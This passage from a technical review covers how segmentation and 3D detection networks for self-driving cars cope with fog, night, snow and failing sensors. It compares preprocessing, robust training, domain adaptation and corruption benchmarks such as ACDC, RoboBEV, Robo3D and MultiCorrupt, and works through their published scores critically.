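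### Restoring or simplifying the image first

Another approach leaves the detector alone and removes the corruption from its input. For fog, this means solving the camera fog equation for the object's original colour:

$$R = \frac{I - L\,(1-t)}{t}$$

With 150 metres of visibility, *t* is about 0.14 for an object 100 metres away. In the earlier example, fog reduced the difference between a dark coat and the wall behind it from 100 brightness levels to 14. Dividing by *t* restores the difference to 100, but also multiplies the camera's noise by about seven. Noise of 2 levels becomes about 15, so the coat stands out from the noise no better than before. Restoration can make an image look more like the training data, but dividing by *t* adds no information about the coat.

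The evidence for image restoration is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues cite work in which removing rain from images improved recognition, but point out that each such method removes only one type of corruption. Sakaridis and colleagues found no reliable benefit from defogging real photographs before segmentation. Restoration can only leave a clear image unchanged or damage it, so the car would need a way to detect when to switch it off.

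The contrast images of Stracke and colleagues, which had helped networks at night, are a simpler kind of preprocessing that does not depend on recognising the weather:

$$z = y - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} y^{(i)}$$

Here *y* is the image, $y^{(i)}$ is the image after *i* rounds of slight blurring, and *d* = 5. If every pixel becomes 50 levels brighter, so does every blurred copy, and *z* stays the same. But if the light halves, *z* also halves, so the method removes only some of the effects of darkness.

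At this stage, the networks had trained only on Cityscapes, so ACDC's conditions were new to them. The table gives their mIoU on ACDC with ordinary colour images and then with the greyscale version of the preprocessing.

| Network | Fog | Rain | Snow | All ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 39.2 → 48.9 | 33.3 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 31.6 | 23.6 → 32.8 |
| Mask2Former | 64.7 → 62.2 | 49.9 → 47.2 | 48.2 → 49.9 | 42.1 → 46.8 |
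| SegFormer | 63.7 → 52.7 | 45.5 → 38.1 | 46.9 → 38.9 | 41.1 → 38.0 |
| InternImage | 84.1 → 80.4 | 74.2 → 70.3 | 74.2 → 71.2 | 72.0 → 67.9 |

In Stracke and colleagues' own results, SegFormer and InternImage do worse with the preprocessing in both fog and snow, which contradicts the paper's claim that it helps across architectures in those conditions. The effect on clean Cityscapes images also varies by network, with DeepLabv3+ staying at about 66.5 and Mask2Former falling from 77.4 to about 74.

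At night, DeepLabv3+ improved from 8.0 to 19.8, but 8.0 is an unusually low starting point. The DeepLabv3+ that Sakaridis and colleagues tested scored 25.0 on ACDC's night images without this preprocessing, although its backbone and test images may have differed. Mask2Former started higher and also improved at night, when it did better with the contrast images than with AllWeatherNet, a network that enhances images taken in bad weather or low light. The method may therefore suit a camera meant for night driving, but a developer would have to test it with the particular network and in every other condition.

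### Changing the network's internal pathways

*Suppress and Diversify* instead changes the network's first stage. A pathway, in its terms, is the series of calculations that leads from the image to one feature channel. The paper measures how sensitive a pathway is by comparing the change in its output with the change in the image:

$$D = \frac{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert}{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert}$$

where *x* and *z* are the clean image and the pathway's output, and the hats mark their corrupted versions. In a ResNet-18 classifier, the researchers switched off half of the first-stage pathways at a time. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the less sensitive half.

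Early in training, the training method keeps the half of the pathways whose output changes least when the image changes. It replaces the other half with copies of these, altered by reordering and flipping their filters. It then freezes this first stage of the network and trains the rest as usual. The finished network needs no extra computing time.

The table shows how the method changed the mIoU of six segmentation networks.

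| Network | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes-C | ACDC, real weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | −2.0 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | −0.9 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | −0.3 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | −0.3 | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| PSPNet | −0.9 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | −0.7 | +3.0 | +0.1 |

The average gain is about 4 points on artificial corruptions but less than 1 in real weather, and most of the real-weather gain comes from GCNet. Mask2Former gains the most on Cityscapes-C but nothing on ACDC, and its night score falls from 25.5 to 23.7. The method also applies noise and contrast changes to choose pathways, so the benchmark's noise and contrast corruptions are not entirely unseen. Gains are smaller in detection, where YOLOv8s rises from 25.5 to 27.0 on COCO-C but loses 1.1 points on clean images.

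These results limit what developers can conclude from the correlation of 0.76 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between scores on artificial corruptions and scores on ACDC. They calculated that correlation across different networks, so it does not show that a method which raises one network's score on the corruptions will also raise its score in real weather. Developers choosing between defences therefore need to compare them on real images.

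### Large pretrained backbones

Changing the backbone makes the largest difference in real weather. Stracke and colleagues used the same Mask2Former design with two backbones, both trained for segmentation only on Cityscapes. It scored 42.1 on ACDC with the older ResNet-50 and 72.0 with the very large InternImage. No other defence in this section gained even half as much on ACDC. DINOv2 had reached 77.7 in *SoMA*'s tests. The Mask2Former comparison does not separate the effects of InternImage's size, design and pretraining.

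The backbone also made a large difference to the detectors in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, though only on artificially corrupted general photographs. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional backbone, was about as robust as the Swin transformers, so a backbone does not have to be a transformer to do well. The DINO detector in that comparison is not part of the DINOv2 family.

Large backbones do not sacrifice accuracy on clean images, but they need much more computing power, which is limited in a car. They also differ from stylised training in that their robustness may come from the variety of their pretraining images rather than from a general ability to handle the unfamiliar. Research cited in *SimROD* (2021), a paper on adapting detectors to new conditions, supports this view. It found that methods tailored to artificial corruptions carried over poorly to natural changes in the data, and that only more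 diverse training data effectively improved robustness to those changes.

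## Adapting Cityscapes models to bad weather and night without new labels

Street images in fog are quick to record, but labelling one for ACDC took more than three hours. Unsupervised domain adaptation avoids this labelling by training a network on labelled images from one set of conditions, the source, and unlabelled images from the conditions it will face, the target. Unlike stylised training, it requires images of the bad weather before the test.

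In the usual benchmark, models train on labelled Cityscapes images (the source) and ACDC's training images without their labels (the target). They are scored by mIoU on ACDC's test images. A second benchmark, for adapting to night, uses 2,416 unlabelled images from Dark Zurich for training and 151 others for testing.

### Training on labels that a network produced

Many current methods build on DAFormer, which keeps two copies of a segmentation network. One copy, the teacher, labels the target images, and the other, the student, trains on those labels. Researchers call them pseudo-labels because nobody has checked them. Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *MIC*, describe the procedure and extend it. Each training step runs as follows:

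1. The student trains on a Cityscapes image with its true labels.
2. The teacher assigns a class to every pixel of an unlabelled target image.
3. The program calculates *q*, the share of pixels for which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds 0.968.
4. It pastes parts of the Cityscapes image into the target image, along with their true labels, and the student trains on the mixture.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

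For the pixels from the target image, the training loss is

$$L^T = -q\sum_i \ln p_i(\hat y_i)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of pixel *i* and $p_i(\hat y_i)$ is the probability that the student gives to that class. The factor *q* applies to the whole image. If 70 per cent of the pixels pass the threshold, every pseudo-label counts with a weight of 0.7, including those the teacher was unsure about.

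The teacher is a running average of the student:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \alpha\,\phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Here φ denotes the teacher's weights, θ the student's, and α is 0.999. At any point in the 40,000 training steps, the teacher's weights are therefore an average of the student's over roughly the last thousand steps, which evens out the student's temporary errors.

HRDA, DAFormer's successor, combines a wide view at low resolution with small crops at full resolution, so the network gets both context and detail. MIC adds a task in which square patches hide 70 per cent of a target image and the student has to predict the classes of the whole image, while the teacher gets the complete image. The student can identify a hidden stretch of pavement only from its surroundings, such as a kerb.

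Hoyer and colleagues tested each part of MIC by adapting DAFormer from computer-game images to Cityscapes. MIC raised the mIoU from 68.3 to 70.6. Without the confidence weight in MIC's extra task, the score was 69.0. When they kept that task but hid no part of the image, the score fell to 50.6, so repeated training on pseudo-labels can greatly lower accuracy if the student has nothing new to learn from them.

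### When a confident label is wrong

Suppose a night image shows unlit sky above a row of roofs. Skies in Cityscapes are bright, so the teacher gives a pixel of this sky a probability of 0.97 for building and 0.02 for sky. Because 0.97 is above the threshold, the student is trained to predict building. It starts at 0.60 for building, and training raises this to, say, 0.98 to reduce the loss. The teacher then moves in the same direction because it is an average of past students.

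In another image, the teacher had narrowly labelled a similar patch correctly, with 0.55 for sky and 0.45 for building. A small shift in its weights makes building score higher, and the student learns the same mistake from this patch too. As more pixels pass the threshold, *q* rises and gives the wrong labels more influence. The true labels from Cityscapes do little to prevent this because they include no dark skies.

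Published results contain failures of this kind, although the papers don't trace them to such a loop. ADVENT, an older method that trains a network to make more confident predictions on target images, has an IoU of 2.0 for sky on Dark Zurich. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapted two sizes of DINOv2 to the same dataset with a method called Rein-A. The larger model had a slightly higher mIoU than the smaller one (71.5 against 70.9) but a much lower IoU for sky (51.2 against 92.5).

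Classes that matter more for safety than sky can also lose accuracy while the mean improves. On Dark Zurich, MIC raised HRDA's mIoU from 55.9 to 60.2, but the IoU for traffic lights fell from 52.7 to 35.5.

### Making foggy and clear features look alike

Object detectors can adapt without pseudo-labels. Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN adds a small classifier that tries to tell from the detector's features whether an image is clear or foggy. The feature network trains to detect objects and, at the same time, to make this classifier fail:

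$$\min_F \max_D \; L_{det}(F) - \lambda\,L_{dom}(F, D)$$

*F* is the detector with its feature network, *D* is the added classifier, $L_{det}$ is the detection loss on labelled clear images, and $L_{dom}$ is the classifier's error on clear and foggy images. If the classifier can no longer tell clear images from foggy ones, the features contain little information about the fog, and what the detector learned on clear images should also work on foggy ones. The method does this for the whole image and for each candidate object.

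The table shows results for detectors adapted from clear Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. SADA is a later version of the same idea that handles objects of different sizes separately.

| Method | mAP | AP, people | AP, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | 32.0 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| SADA | 44.0 | 48.5 | 62.1 |
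| SADA with MIC | 47.6 | 50.9 | 67.0 |

The benchmark is unusually favourable to feature alignment because clear and foggy Cityscapes contain exactly the same objects. Real snowy streets may have fewer cyclists than summer ones. Matching the overall features could then give some other object in the snow features like a cyclist's, since the formula doesn't require features to match class by class.

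### Using a clear image of the same place

Refign corrects pseudo-labels with the paired clear images from ACDC and Dark Zurich. It matches points between the two images, shifts the clear image's prediction to the other image's viewpoint, and combines the two predictions. It gives the clear image's prediction less weight where the match is unreliable, since cars and pedestrians will have moved.

In the earlier example, the network assigns the bright sky above the roofs in the clear image a probability of 0.99 for sky and 0.01 for building. Averaging these equally with the night prediction gives about 0.51 for sky and 0.49 for building, which is just enough to correct the label.

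The clear images are needed only during training, and a company whose cars drive the same roads all year would collect them anyway. But they do not make up for a weaker network. DANNet, an older method that also uses them, scored 50.0 on ACDC, while DAFormer scored 55.4 without them.

### Adapting while driving

All these methods finish training before the car sets off. Test-time adaptation keeps updating the network as new images arrive, so it could respond to conditions that nobody recorded in advance. CoTTA does this over a long series of changing conditions. It also trains a student on labels from a slowly changing teacher, but uses no labelled images while adapting. When the teacher is unsure, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image.

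Without true labels, errors such as misclassifying a dark sky can accumulate from one image to the next, which researchers call drift. The network can also forget classes that rarely appear in recent images. An hour on an empty motorway supplies tens of thousands of images of road and sky but hardly any of pedestrians, so the updates may weaken the network's ability to recognise people before the car enters a town.

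CoTTA limits both risks by resetting a few randomly chosen weights to their original values at every update. If each update resets 1 per cent of the weights, about 63 per cent will have been reset at least once after 100 updates. The resets keep the network near its starting point, but they remove useful changes along with harmful ones and do not show whether the current labels are right.

### Scores from the first methods to the present

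Newer work has improved both the adaptation and the underlying network. In *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep HRDA's network but train a separate program, HeuSCM, to choose which classes to paste into the target images at each stage. In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine MIC with DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. Their program copies clearly recognisable patches of a class such as road over doubtful patches of the same class in the same image, and the student must give the same answer for both versions.

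The table gives test mIoU. The first and last rows are models that trained on Cityscapes alone.

| Model | Target images in training | ACDC | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | None | 41.6 | |
| ADVENT | Unlabelled | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| DANNet | Unlabelled, with clear images | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| DAFormer | Unlabelled | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| HRDA | Unlabelled | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| MIC | Unlabelled | 70.4 | 60.2 |
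| HeuSCM | Unlabelled | 72.9 | |
| ICM with DINOv3 | Unlabelled | 75.7 | |
| Rein-A with DINOv2, large | Unlabelled | 77.7 | 70.9 |
| Rein-A with DINOv2, giant | Unlabelled | 78.4 | 71.5 |
| SoMA | None | 78.8 | |

Li and colleagues call 75.7 the best result for adaptation to ACDC, but Wei and colleagues had reported 78.4 a year earlier. *Ultra* reports 52.8 on the Dark Zurich validation images, so that figure is not comparable with the others.

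Some of these networks are too slow for a car. Hoyer and colleagues measured HRDA at 0.8 images a second on a Titan RTX graphics card, with or without MIC. At that rate, a car going 50 kilometres an hour would travel 17 metres between images. DAFormer processed 8.6 images a second on a smaller card.

MIC scored 4.6 points below HRNet trained with ACDC's labels, but Rein-A, which was not trained on those labels, matched ViT-Adapter, the best supervised network that Leta and colleagues list. The labels may still be useful, because the backbones differ and none of these comparisons includes a DINOv2 model trained on ACDC's labels, which might score higher.

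### How much comes from adaptation

*SoMA*, in the last row of the table, scored higher than every adapted model without training on any ACDC images, which raises the question of how much adaptation contributes. Answering it requires comparing the same network before and after adaptation, and results from three papers allow a rough comparison.

Wei and colleagues report that HRDA scores 59.7 on ACDC's validation images after training on Cityscapes alone, and Hoyer and colleagues report 65.3 after adaptation. *FRIEREN* (2025) trained a network that scored 81.9 on Cityscapes but only 61.9 on ACDC. Further training with pseudo-labels raised the ACDC score to 66.1, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Wei and colleagues' own models score between 71.9 and 72.5 on the validation images with DINOv2 and no adaptation, and Rein-A scores 76.9. They do not name the backbone behind the 76.9, but if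 it is also DINOv2, the gain is between 4.4 and 5.0 points.

Adaptation therefore adds about 4 to 6 points to a given network. Changing the network matters much more. When both train only on Cityscapes, a fully retrained DINOv2 scores about 36 points higher than DeepLabv3+. Li and colleagues also gained more from changing the network, though the difference was smaller. Their result is 5.3 points above MIC, of which the new patch-copying step accounts for 1.3 to 2.0 and the change to DINOv3 for most of the rest. Better adaptation methods still help when the network stays the same. HeuSCM, for example, scores 4.9 points higher than HRDA.

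The size of the training images can matter as much as adaptation. *SoMA* scored 74.4 on ACDC when trained on crops 512 pixels wide and 78.8 with crops of 1,024 pixels. At night, the larger crops raised its score from 61.7 to 73.2. On the test images, Wei and colleagues report 77.6 before adaptation and 78.4 after it. This small difference understates what adaptation contributed, because *SoMA* lists the unadapted model as trained on the larger crops, while Wei and colleagues describe 512-pixel crops for adaptation.

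Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman compared adaptation with ordinary training on the same DINOv2 backbone in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025). Their target was Cityscapes, so the results are more about a change of place and camera than about bad weather. With labelled images from BDD100K alone, adaptation raised the score from 77.7 to 80.3. When they added labelled images from ACDC and Mapillary Vistas, a varied street dataset, ordinary training reached 83.0 and adaptation 82.7. They conclude that adaptation is useful mainly when the labelled data do not cover the conditions a car will meet.

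### What a developer would still need

Adaptation requires recordings of the condition the car will face. Englert and colleagues argue that developers would rather record at their convenience than wait for snow or fog, and would want the network to learn about weather from its pretraining and labelled data. A manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road may not have to wait long, but a small company preparing for its first winter would. The recordings may also be less useful in practice than on the ACDC benchmark, where training and test images share a camera and a region. Part of the gain on ACDC therefore probably has little to do with the weather.

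Methods that adapt models "without labels" often use labels to choose their settings. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on ACDC's 406 validation images, which took about 1,340 hours to label, at 3.3 hours each. Wei and colleagues tried 15 combinations of two settings that control how strongly the pseudo-labels count, and scored them on the same labelled images. The results ranged from 70.5 to 76.9, and a developer without labels could not have told which combinations scored well. The worst combination scored below the 71.9 to 72.5 that their DINOv2 models achieve with no adaptation.

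A company that has to label some images anyway may do better to train on them. Englert and colleagues started from a network trained on computer-generated streets, which scored 79.7 on Cityscapes. Adaptation with unlabelled Cityscapes images raised this to 81.5, while further training on 186 labelled ones raised it to 83.0. Using both gave 85.1, the same as training on all the Cityscapes labels. These experiments don't show that so few labels would be enough for fog or night, where the images vary more, but the result makes it sensible to start by labelling a small set.

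Updating networks on the road also complicates safety testing, because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Two cars that leave the factory with identical networks would soon have different ones if each adapted to its own journey, and engineers would have approved neither. After a crash, investigators would need to know which weights were in use at the time. Any safeguard that accepts or rejects updates would need a reliable measure of accuracy, which unlabelled images do not provide.

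Adapting the network before release avoids this, because engineers can then freeze it and test it. Wei and colleagues change only a small part of the network. For the giant DINOv2, that part takes up 0.11 gigabytes, compared with 4.35 gigabytes for the full backbone. A car could therefore store separately tested versions for fog, snow and night and switch between them, as long as it recognised the condition correctly and had a version for combinations such as rain at night.

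## KITTI-C, RoboBEV and Robo3D: corrupted and failing sensors in 3D detection

KITTI-C, RoboBEV and Robo3D are benchmarks that test 3D detectors on corrupted or missing sensor data. They cover weather and noise, as well as failures that a test on single images cannot represent, such as a failed camera, missing laser beams, or a misaligned camera and LiDAR. Three benchmarks each have their own dataset called "nuScenes-C" and two have a "KITTI-C", so scores under the same name may come from different tests.

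### From points and pixels to 3D boxes

A LiDAR scan is an irregular cloud of points. Detectors such as CenterPoint sort the points into a grid of small cells called voxels or into vertical columns called pillars. A network computes features for each occupied cell, combines them with those of neighbouring cells, and predicts a box for each object. Other detectors, such as PointRCNN, work on the points directly.

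A camera-only detector has to infer distances. Surround-view detectors combine the images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the ground seen from above with the car at its centre. BEVDet estimates a distance for every pixel and places the pixel's features in the matching cell of the map, so a wrong estimate can put them in the wrong cell. DETR3D skips this estimate and instead projects candidate 3D positions into the images and collects the features there. BEVFormer similarly collects image features for each cell of the map, and also uses earlier frames. Fusion detectors such as BEVFusion combine features from images and laser points on one map.

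nuScenes scores detectors by mAP and by the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also counts how accurate the boxes are:

$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,mAP + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors $e_k$ concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. For PETRv2, a camera-only detector, *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports an mAP of 0.398 and errors of 0.753, 0.269, 0.498, 0.431 and 0.184, in that order. The five terms $1 - e_k$ add up to 2.865, so the NDS is (1.989 + 2.865)/10 = 0.485, or 48.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

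The benchmark measures these errors only on objects the detector finds. A detector that misses half the road users but places the others accurately loses little in the second half of the formula, so NDS can understate a failure that causes missed objects.

### Twenty-seven corruptions for cameras and LiDAR

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied 27 corruptions at five severities to KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

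| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | noise, missing points, a narrowed LiDAR view |
| Motion | 3 | fast-moving objects, motion blur, faulty motion compensation |
| Object | 8 | stretched, sheared or turned objects, or ones with missing points |
| Alignment | 2 | camera and LiDAR out of position or out of step |

The table gives mAP on their nuScenes-C for a camera-only, a LiDAR-only and a fusion detector.

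| Data | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Average over corruptions | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Impulse noise in images | 14.0 | | 64.3 |
| Narrowed LiDAR view | | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion compensation | | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Camera and LiDAR out of step | | | 49.0 |

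BEVFormer loses the most accuracy in snow, CenterPoint with faulty motion compensation, and BEVFusion with a narrowed LiDAR view. The averages are not comparable across the columns, because BEVFormer was tested on 12 of the corruptions, CenterPoint on 21 and BEVFusion on all 27. Many of the LiDAR corruptions are mild, which raises the averages of the detectors that use LiDAR.

Motion compensation uses an estimate of the car's own movement during a scan to put the LiDAR points back in place. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about 0.7 metres while the nuScenes LiDAR makes one turn. The corruption adds noise to the estimate. Its mildest setting shifts a point 50 metres away by about a metre and its strongest by about five, which resembles a serious fault more than ordinary driving. Dong and colleagues conclude that motion corruptions threaten detectors most, but this ranking depends on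 the strength they chose for each corruption.

Adding a camera to LiDAR does not always help. On clean KITTI data, the fusion detector Focals Conv has an AP for cars of 85.9, slightly higher than the 84.4 of the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN. In KITTI-C's fog, Focals Conv drops to 44.6, while PV-RCNN drops only to 79.5. The fog corrupts both of the fusion detector's inputs, and poor images can make it miss objects it would have found from the LiDAR points alone. On nuScenes-C, fusion keeps its lead in fog and snow. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rain in nuScenes' training data prepares detectors for bad weather.

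Some of the fog results look like artefacts of the simulation. PV-RCNN's AP for pedestrians on KITTI-C falls from 54.5 to an average of 0.7 over the five fog densities, so it can be no higher than about 3 even in the lightest fog. Visibility in that fog is 600 metres, and a person 30 metres away still returns about 74 per cent of the usual echo. TransFusion, a fusion detector, drops from a score of 60.2 to 0.8 in fog on Waymo-C but keeps most of its score on nuScenes-C. Real fog is unlikely to affect three datasets so differently. The simulator may be poorly matched to the echo intensities recorded in some of the datasets.

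Dong and colleagues also report that scores in simulated weather agree with scores in real weather. This is largely true for LiDAR and fusion detectors in rain, but BEVFormer scores 25.0 in simulated rain and 44.0 on real rainy scenes, higher than its 41.0 on sunny ones. Darkness hardly affects LiDAR, yet CenterPoint falls from 56.7 by day to 31.0 on real night scenes, so much of the drop must come from other differences between the scenes. Darkness therefore cannot explain all of BEVFormer's drop from 41.9 to 21.2 either.

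### RoboBEV: scoring cameras against a reference detector

RoboBEV tests surround-view detectors on nuScenes with eight camera corruptions at three severities. In the extended version of the benchmark, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, compare each detector's errors with those of DETR3D:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_s (1-NDS_{c,s})}{\sum_s (1-NDS^{ref}_{c,s})}$$

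In snow, BEVFormer has an average NDS of 0.186 and DETR3D, the reference detector, has 0.191. BEVFormer's corruption error is therefore 0.814/0.809, or 100.7 per cent, slightly worse than the reference, although its clean score is 9.5 points higher. Unlike Kamann and Rother's measure for segmentation, corruption error does not subtract the clean error, so a detector can improve it by being more accurate on clean data. Xie and colleagues therefore also report the share of the clean NDS that each detector keeps.

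| Detector | Clean NDS | Mean corruption error | Kept: cameras lost | Kept: frames lost | Kept: dark | Kept: fog | Kept: snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 100.0% | 68% | 62% | 66% | 93% | 45% |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 98.0% | 61% | 58% | 49% | 79% | 36% |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 100.0% | 53% | 48% | 46% | 71% | 42% |
| BEVDet (tiny) | 40.4 | 116.5% | 65% | 52% | 12% | 61% | 17% |
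| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 92.9% | 71% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 26% |

Sparse4D scores 12 points higher than DETR3D on clean data, but its average error under corruption is the same. BEVDet nearly fails in the dark and in snow. These two corruptions also cause the largest errors in the distance estimates of BEVDepth, a related detector, which supports Xie and colleagues' explanation that detectors relying on estimated distances are more fragile. The tiny BEVDet's Swin transformer backbone also weakens it in the dark. With a ResNet-101 instead, BEVDet keeps 29 per cent of its clean score. Transformer backbones were more robust in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, but that finding cannot be assumed to hold for 3D detection at night.

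### When one of six cameras goes dark

The views of the six nuScenes cameras overlap slightly. Chen and colleagues removed each camera in turn, along with its earlier frames, and measured how many objects PETRv2 still found. Their method, M-BEV, trains the detector to fill in the missing view. The table gives mAP.

| Missing camera | PETRv2 | PETRv2 with M-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 40.4 |
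| Front | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Front right | 32.9 | 36.7 |
| Front left | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| Back | 21.8 | 32.1 |
| Back left | 35.1 | 36.9 |
| Back right | 35.4 | 37.3 |

Without the back camera, PETRv2 loses 45 per cent of its mAP but only 25 per cent of its NDS. This camera covers about 110 degrees, more than any of the others but less than a third of the full circle, so losing it probably also disturbs detection elsewhere, unless the objects in the test are concentrated behind the car. The average position error of the objects that PETRv2 still finds rises from 0.75 to 1.02 metres. Other detectors depend more on other cameras. *BEV-SAN* (2022) found that the front camera was the most important for BEVDepth, whose mAP dropped by 6.8 points without it.

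M-BEV fills in the outer parts of the missing view with features from the neighbouring cameras, and a small network reconstructs the middle. In a test that switched off one randomly chosen camera, it raised mAP from 31.2 to 35.0. About two thirds of that gain comes from training with cameras switched off at random, which alone reaches 33.7. The large improvement for the back camera is specific to PETRv2. In BEVStereo, another detector, M-BEV raises mAP without the back camera by only 2 points. Chen and colleagues observe that M-BEV can recover vehicles near the overlaps between cameras, but that small and distant objects are still hard to detect in the middle of the missing view, which is where a motorcycle coming up directly behind the car would be if the back camera failed.

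When a camera fails, a detector can for a short time still use the camera's earlier frames, shifted to allow for the car's movement. SOLOFusion uses up to 16 frames this way. Xie and colleagues found that its short-history and long-history versions each keep 65 per cent of their NDS when cameras fail, while the version that combines both keeps 71 per cent. When individual frames go missing, the short-history version keeps 56 per cent, the long-history version 51 per cent and the combined version 64 per cent. BEVFormer also uses earlier frames but keeps less of its NDS than DETR3D, which doesn't use them.

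These percentages use NDS, which makes the detectors look more robust than they are. In the first version of the benchmark, *RoboBEV* (2023), the mAP of SOLOFusion, the best detector in the table, falls from 43.0 to 15.9 when cameras fail, or 37 per cent of its original value. The test switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, leaving 39 per cent of the views on average. SOLOFusion therefore finds about as much as one would expect if it detected nothing in the missing views.

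Using past frames can also do harm when a corruption lasts. Xie and colleagues measured how far BEVFormer's features drifted from their clean values over a series of corrupted frames. The error grew from frame to frame, although it stayed lower than without past frames.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this accumulation in *RESBev* by predicting the current bird's-eye view from the previous one and the car's movement, then using the prediction to pick out reliable information from the corrupted images. In a preliminary test, they compared ways of using past data to mark vehicles on the map when the images were noisy.

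| Information used | IoU for vehicles |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 15.5 |
| Current and earlier frames, combined by attention | 20.2 |
| Current and earlier frames, combined recurrently | 22.3 |
| Prediction from earlier frames only | 30.1 |

The prediction does best without the current images, which shows how much harm corrupted images can do. But Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction cannot include a car that has only just come into view, so their full method adds current information back. When a camera is completely dark, there is no current information to add for that direction.

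### Robo3D: missing beams and other cars' lasers

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scoring to LiDAR, with CenterPoint as the reference for detectors and MinkUNet, a voxel-based network, as the reference for segmentation. It tests 34 models under eight corruptions. The LiDAR simulators described earlier generate fog, snow and wet ground. Three more corruptions are the loss of whole beams to dust or insects on the sensor; crosstalk, in which pulses from another car's LiDAR create false points; and incomplete echoes from dark cars. The last two are motion blur and a switch to a LiDAR with fewer beams.

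On Robo3D's KITTI-C, PointPillars has a mean corruption error of 110.7 per cent and PV-RCNN 90.0. A version of Part-A² has the lowest error, at 82.2. Detectors coped better than segmentation networks with small shifts in individual points, because a detector can still place a box correctly when a few points are misplaced, whereas a segmentation network has to label every point. Segmentation networks were steadier in fog, in snow and on wet ground.

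Kong and colleagues recommend voxels over methods that flatten the scan into a 2D image, but their results show that this advice depends heavily on the dataset. Under crosstalk, GFNet, a segmentation network that uses flattened views, has almost twice the reference network's error on data from KITTI's 64-beam scanner, but less than half of it on nuScenes, which has a 32-beam scanner. A manufacturer that changes its LiDAR would therefore have to repeat the tests. Robo3D also applies one corruption at a time, whereas a car in winter may meet snow, wet ground and a dirty sensor together.

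### When cameras and LiDAR fail or disagree

The fusion models that Xie and colleagues tested had learned to depend on LiDAR, which fog and snow can degrade badly, even though fusion is often presented as protection against the loss of a sensor. When they blacked out all the cameras, BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 68.5 to 62.5. When they kept all the cameras but removed the laser points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car, it fell to 7.9. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scores 35.6, so the fusion detector was not making proper use of its working cameras. With no laser points at all, the fusion models had an NDS of zero.

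A damaged sensor can also be worse than none. With darkened images, BEVFusion's NDS is 67.9, against 69.3 for its LiDAR-only version.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors under ten corruptions at three severities. The table shows the percentage of clean NDS that each detector kept.

| Detector | Beams removed | Points removed | Camera frames missing | Fog | Out of position | Out of step | All ten |
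|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 78.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| SparseFusion | 68.9 | 87.9 | 95.4 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| BEVFusion | 67.6 | 87.2 | 97.4 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| TransFusion | 63.3 | 85.1 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 65.5 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 58.3 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

Removing 70 to 90 per cent of LiDAR points at random harms detection less than cutting the scanner from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4. Random removal leaves a few points on most objects, but missing beams leave empty bands, and a distant pedestrian can fall entirely inside one. Counting the points a LiDAR returns is therefore not enough to check that it is working properly.

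Timing errors make every detector less accurate. If the camera image is a tenth of a second older than the laser scan, a car crossing at 50 kilometres an hour appears 1.4 metres away from its laser points. The two sensors then seem to show different objects, or one object in the wrong place.

Results for misaligned sensors differ between benchmarks, but "misalignment" can mean two different faults. BEVFusion keeps 70.5 per cent of its NDS in Beemelmanns and colleagues' MultiCorrupt, but almost its entire score in Dong and colleagues' test. Dong and colleagues change only the calibration that links the two sensors, while MultiCorrupt lists misalignment among the corruptions that disturb the LiDAR data. If the LiDAR points are rotated by 3 degrees, a car 50 metres away shifts by 2.6 metres, and its predicted box falls outside three of nuScenes' four distance limits however well the detector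 works.

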